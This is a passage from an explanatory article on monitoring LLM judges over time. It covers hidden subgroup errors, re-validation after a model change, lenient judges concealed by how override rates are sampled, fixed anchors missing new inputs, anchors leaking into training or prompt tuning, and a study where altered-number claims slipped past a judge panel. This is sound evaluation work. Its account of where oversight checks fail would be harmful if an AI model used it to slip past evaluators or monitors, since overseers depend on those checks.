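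A good overall result can hide a problem in one group. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) found that several judges' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well across all subjects combined, but that the combined result could hide large differences between subjects. If a judge is right on 95 percent of 900 English replies and 70 percent of 100 Spanish ones, its overall accuracy is still 92.5 percent.

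A new model behind the product is a reason to re-validate the judge, but it is easy to overlook because the judge hasn't changed. The earlier release example showed the danger of reusing the judge's old error rates, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) found that even moderate differences in those rates between models distort the estimates, especially in comparisons.

The override rate, the share of a judge's verdicts that human reviewers overturn, can rise even if the judge hasn't changed. If people review 200 cases a month and the rate rises from 2 to 6 percent, the increase is just large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, but reviewers may have become stricter or the cases harder. If people review only the outputs that the judge failed, they will find good outputs it wrongly rejected but none of the bad ones it passed, so a lenient judge could have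 a very low override rate. Reviewers should therefore also see a random sample of passes, without knowing the judge's verdict on any case.

### What fixed anchors miss

Because anchors stay the same, they can't represent kinds of input that appear later. If customers start sending screenshots and the judge passes most wrong answers about them, its scores on the old text-only anchors will not change. The anchors would also not reveal the judge's leniency towards the wordier version in the release example. In Li's method, a "system" verdict therefore means that something other than a change in the judge has altered the live outputs or their scores. The cause could be harder questions from users as well as worse answers.

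*JuryProbe* (2026) tested how much new inputs can worsen the verdicts of a panel of judges that checks factual claims without a reference source. The researchers started with claims the panel could check reliably, then replaced some or all of the false ones with claims that had altered numbers. When all the false claims had altered numbers, the panel accepted up to 42.9 percent of them. When only a tenth did, a check with fresh labels raised a warning in nine of ten trials. With altered names instead of numbers, it raised one in only three of ten, so even a check with fresh labels can miss a problem while it is still rare.

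Anchors also lose their value if they and their labels leak into a judge's training data, because the judge could then reproduce those labels while its scores on everything else got worse. Sunkavalli tested for signs of this by giving the judges the first 150 words of public essays and measuring how closely their continuations matched the originals. No judge's continuations were suspiciously close, but the test detects only near-verbatim memorization.

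Leaks can happen inside the team too, when someone tunes the judge's prompt until it does well on the anchors. Keeping a separate set of examples for tuning prevents this. The team should also check whether the provider may train on the text it receives, because every re-scoring sends it the anchors again.

Human standards change as well. If a company extends its refund period from 30 days to 60, an anchor reply that refuses a refund on day 45 becomes wrong. A judge with the new policy in its rubric will disagree with the old label, which may set off the anchor alarm even though the judge is correct. A gradual shift in what people consider a helpful tone is harder to notice because, unlike a policy change, it isn't written down. The team can look for it by having people relabel some old anchors each year without seeing the original labels.

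Li recommends refreshing the anchors periodically but leaves open how best to do it. Replacing a quarter of them at a time keeps some continuity. Before each replacement, the team should re-score the old set. Otherwise, if the judge has just changed, it would supply the starting scores for the new anchors, and the change would become part of the baseline. After the replacement, the running totals of evidence restart from 1.

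Between refreshes, the team needs fresh human labels on random live outputs, because only these measure the judge's errors on the product's current outputs. A small monthly sample is enough to reveal new kinds of failure but not to measure error rates precisely. For the judge in the earlier examples, with a specificity of 0.70 and 23 percent of outputs bad, 50 labels a month would include about 12 bad outputs. The margin of error on specificity would be about 26 percentage points after one month and 15 after three.

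A team can learn more from the same number of human labels by choosing more carefully which outputs to label. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method that sends each new output to a person with a probability that can depend on its scores from several cheap judges. The method keeps the long-run share of labelled outputs within a budget, and its margin of error remains valid whenever the team checks the results. A team could use this method to label more of the outputs on which its judges disagree. Every output still needs some chance of selection, including those that all the judges pass, because the judges may all make the same mistake.
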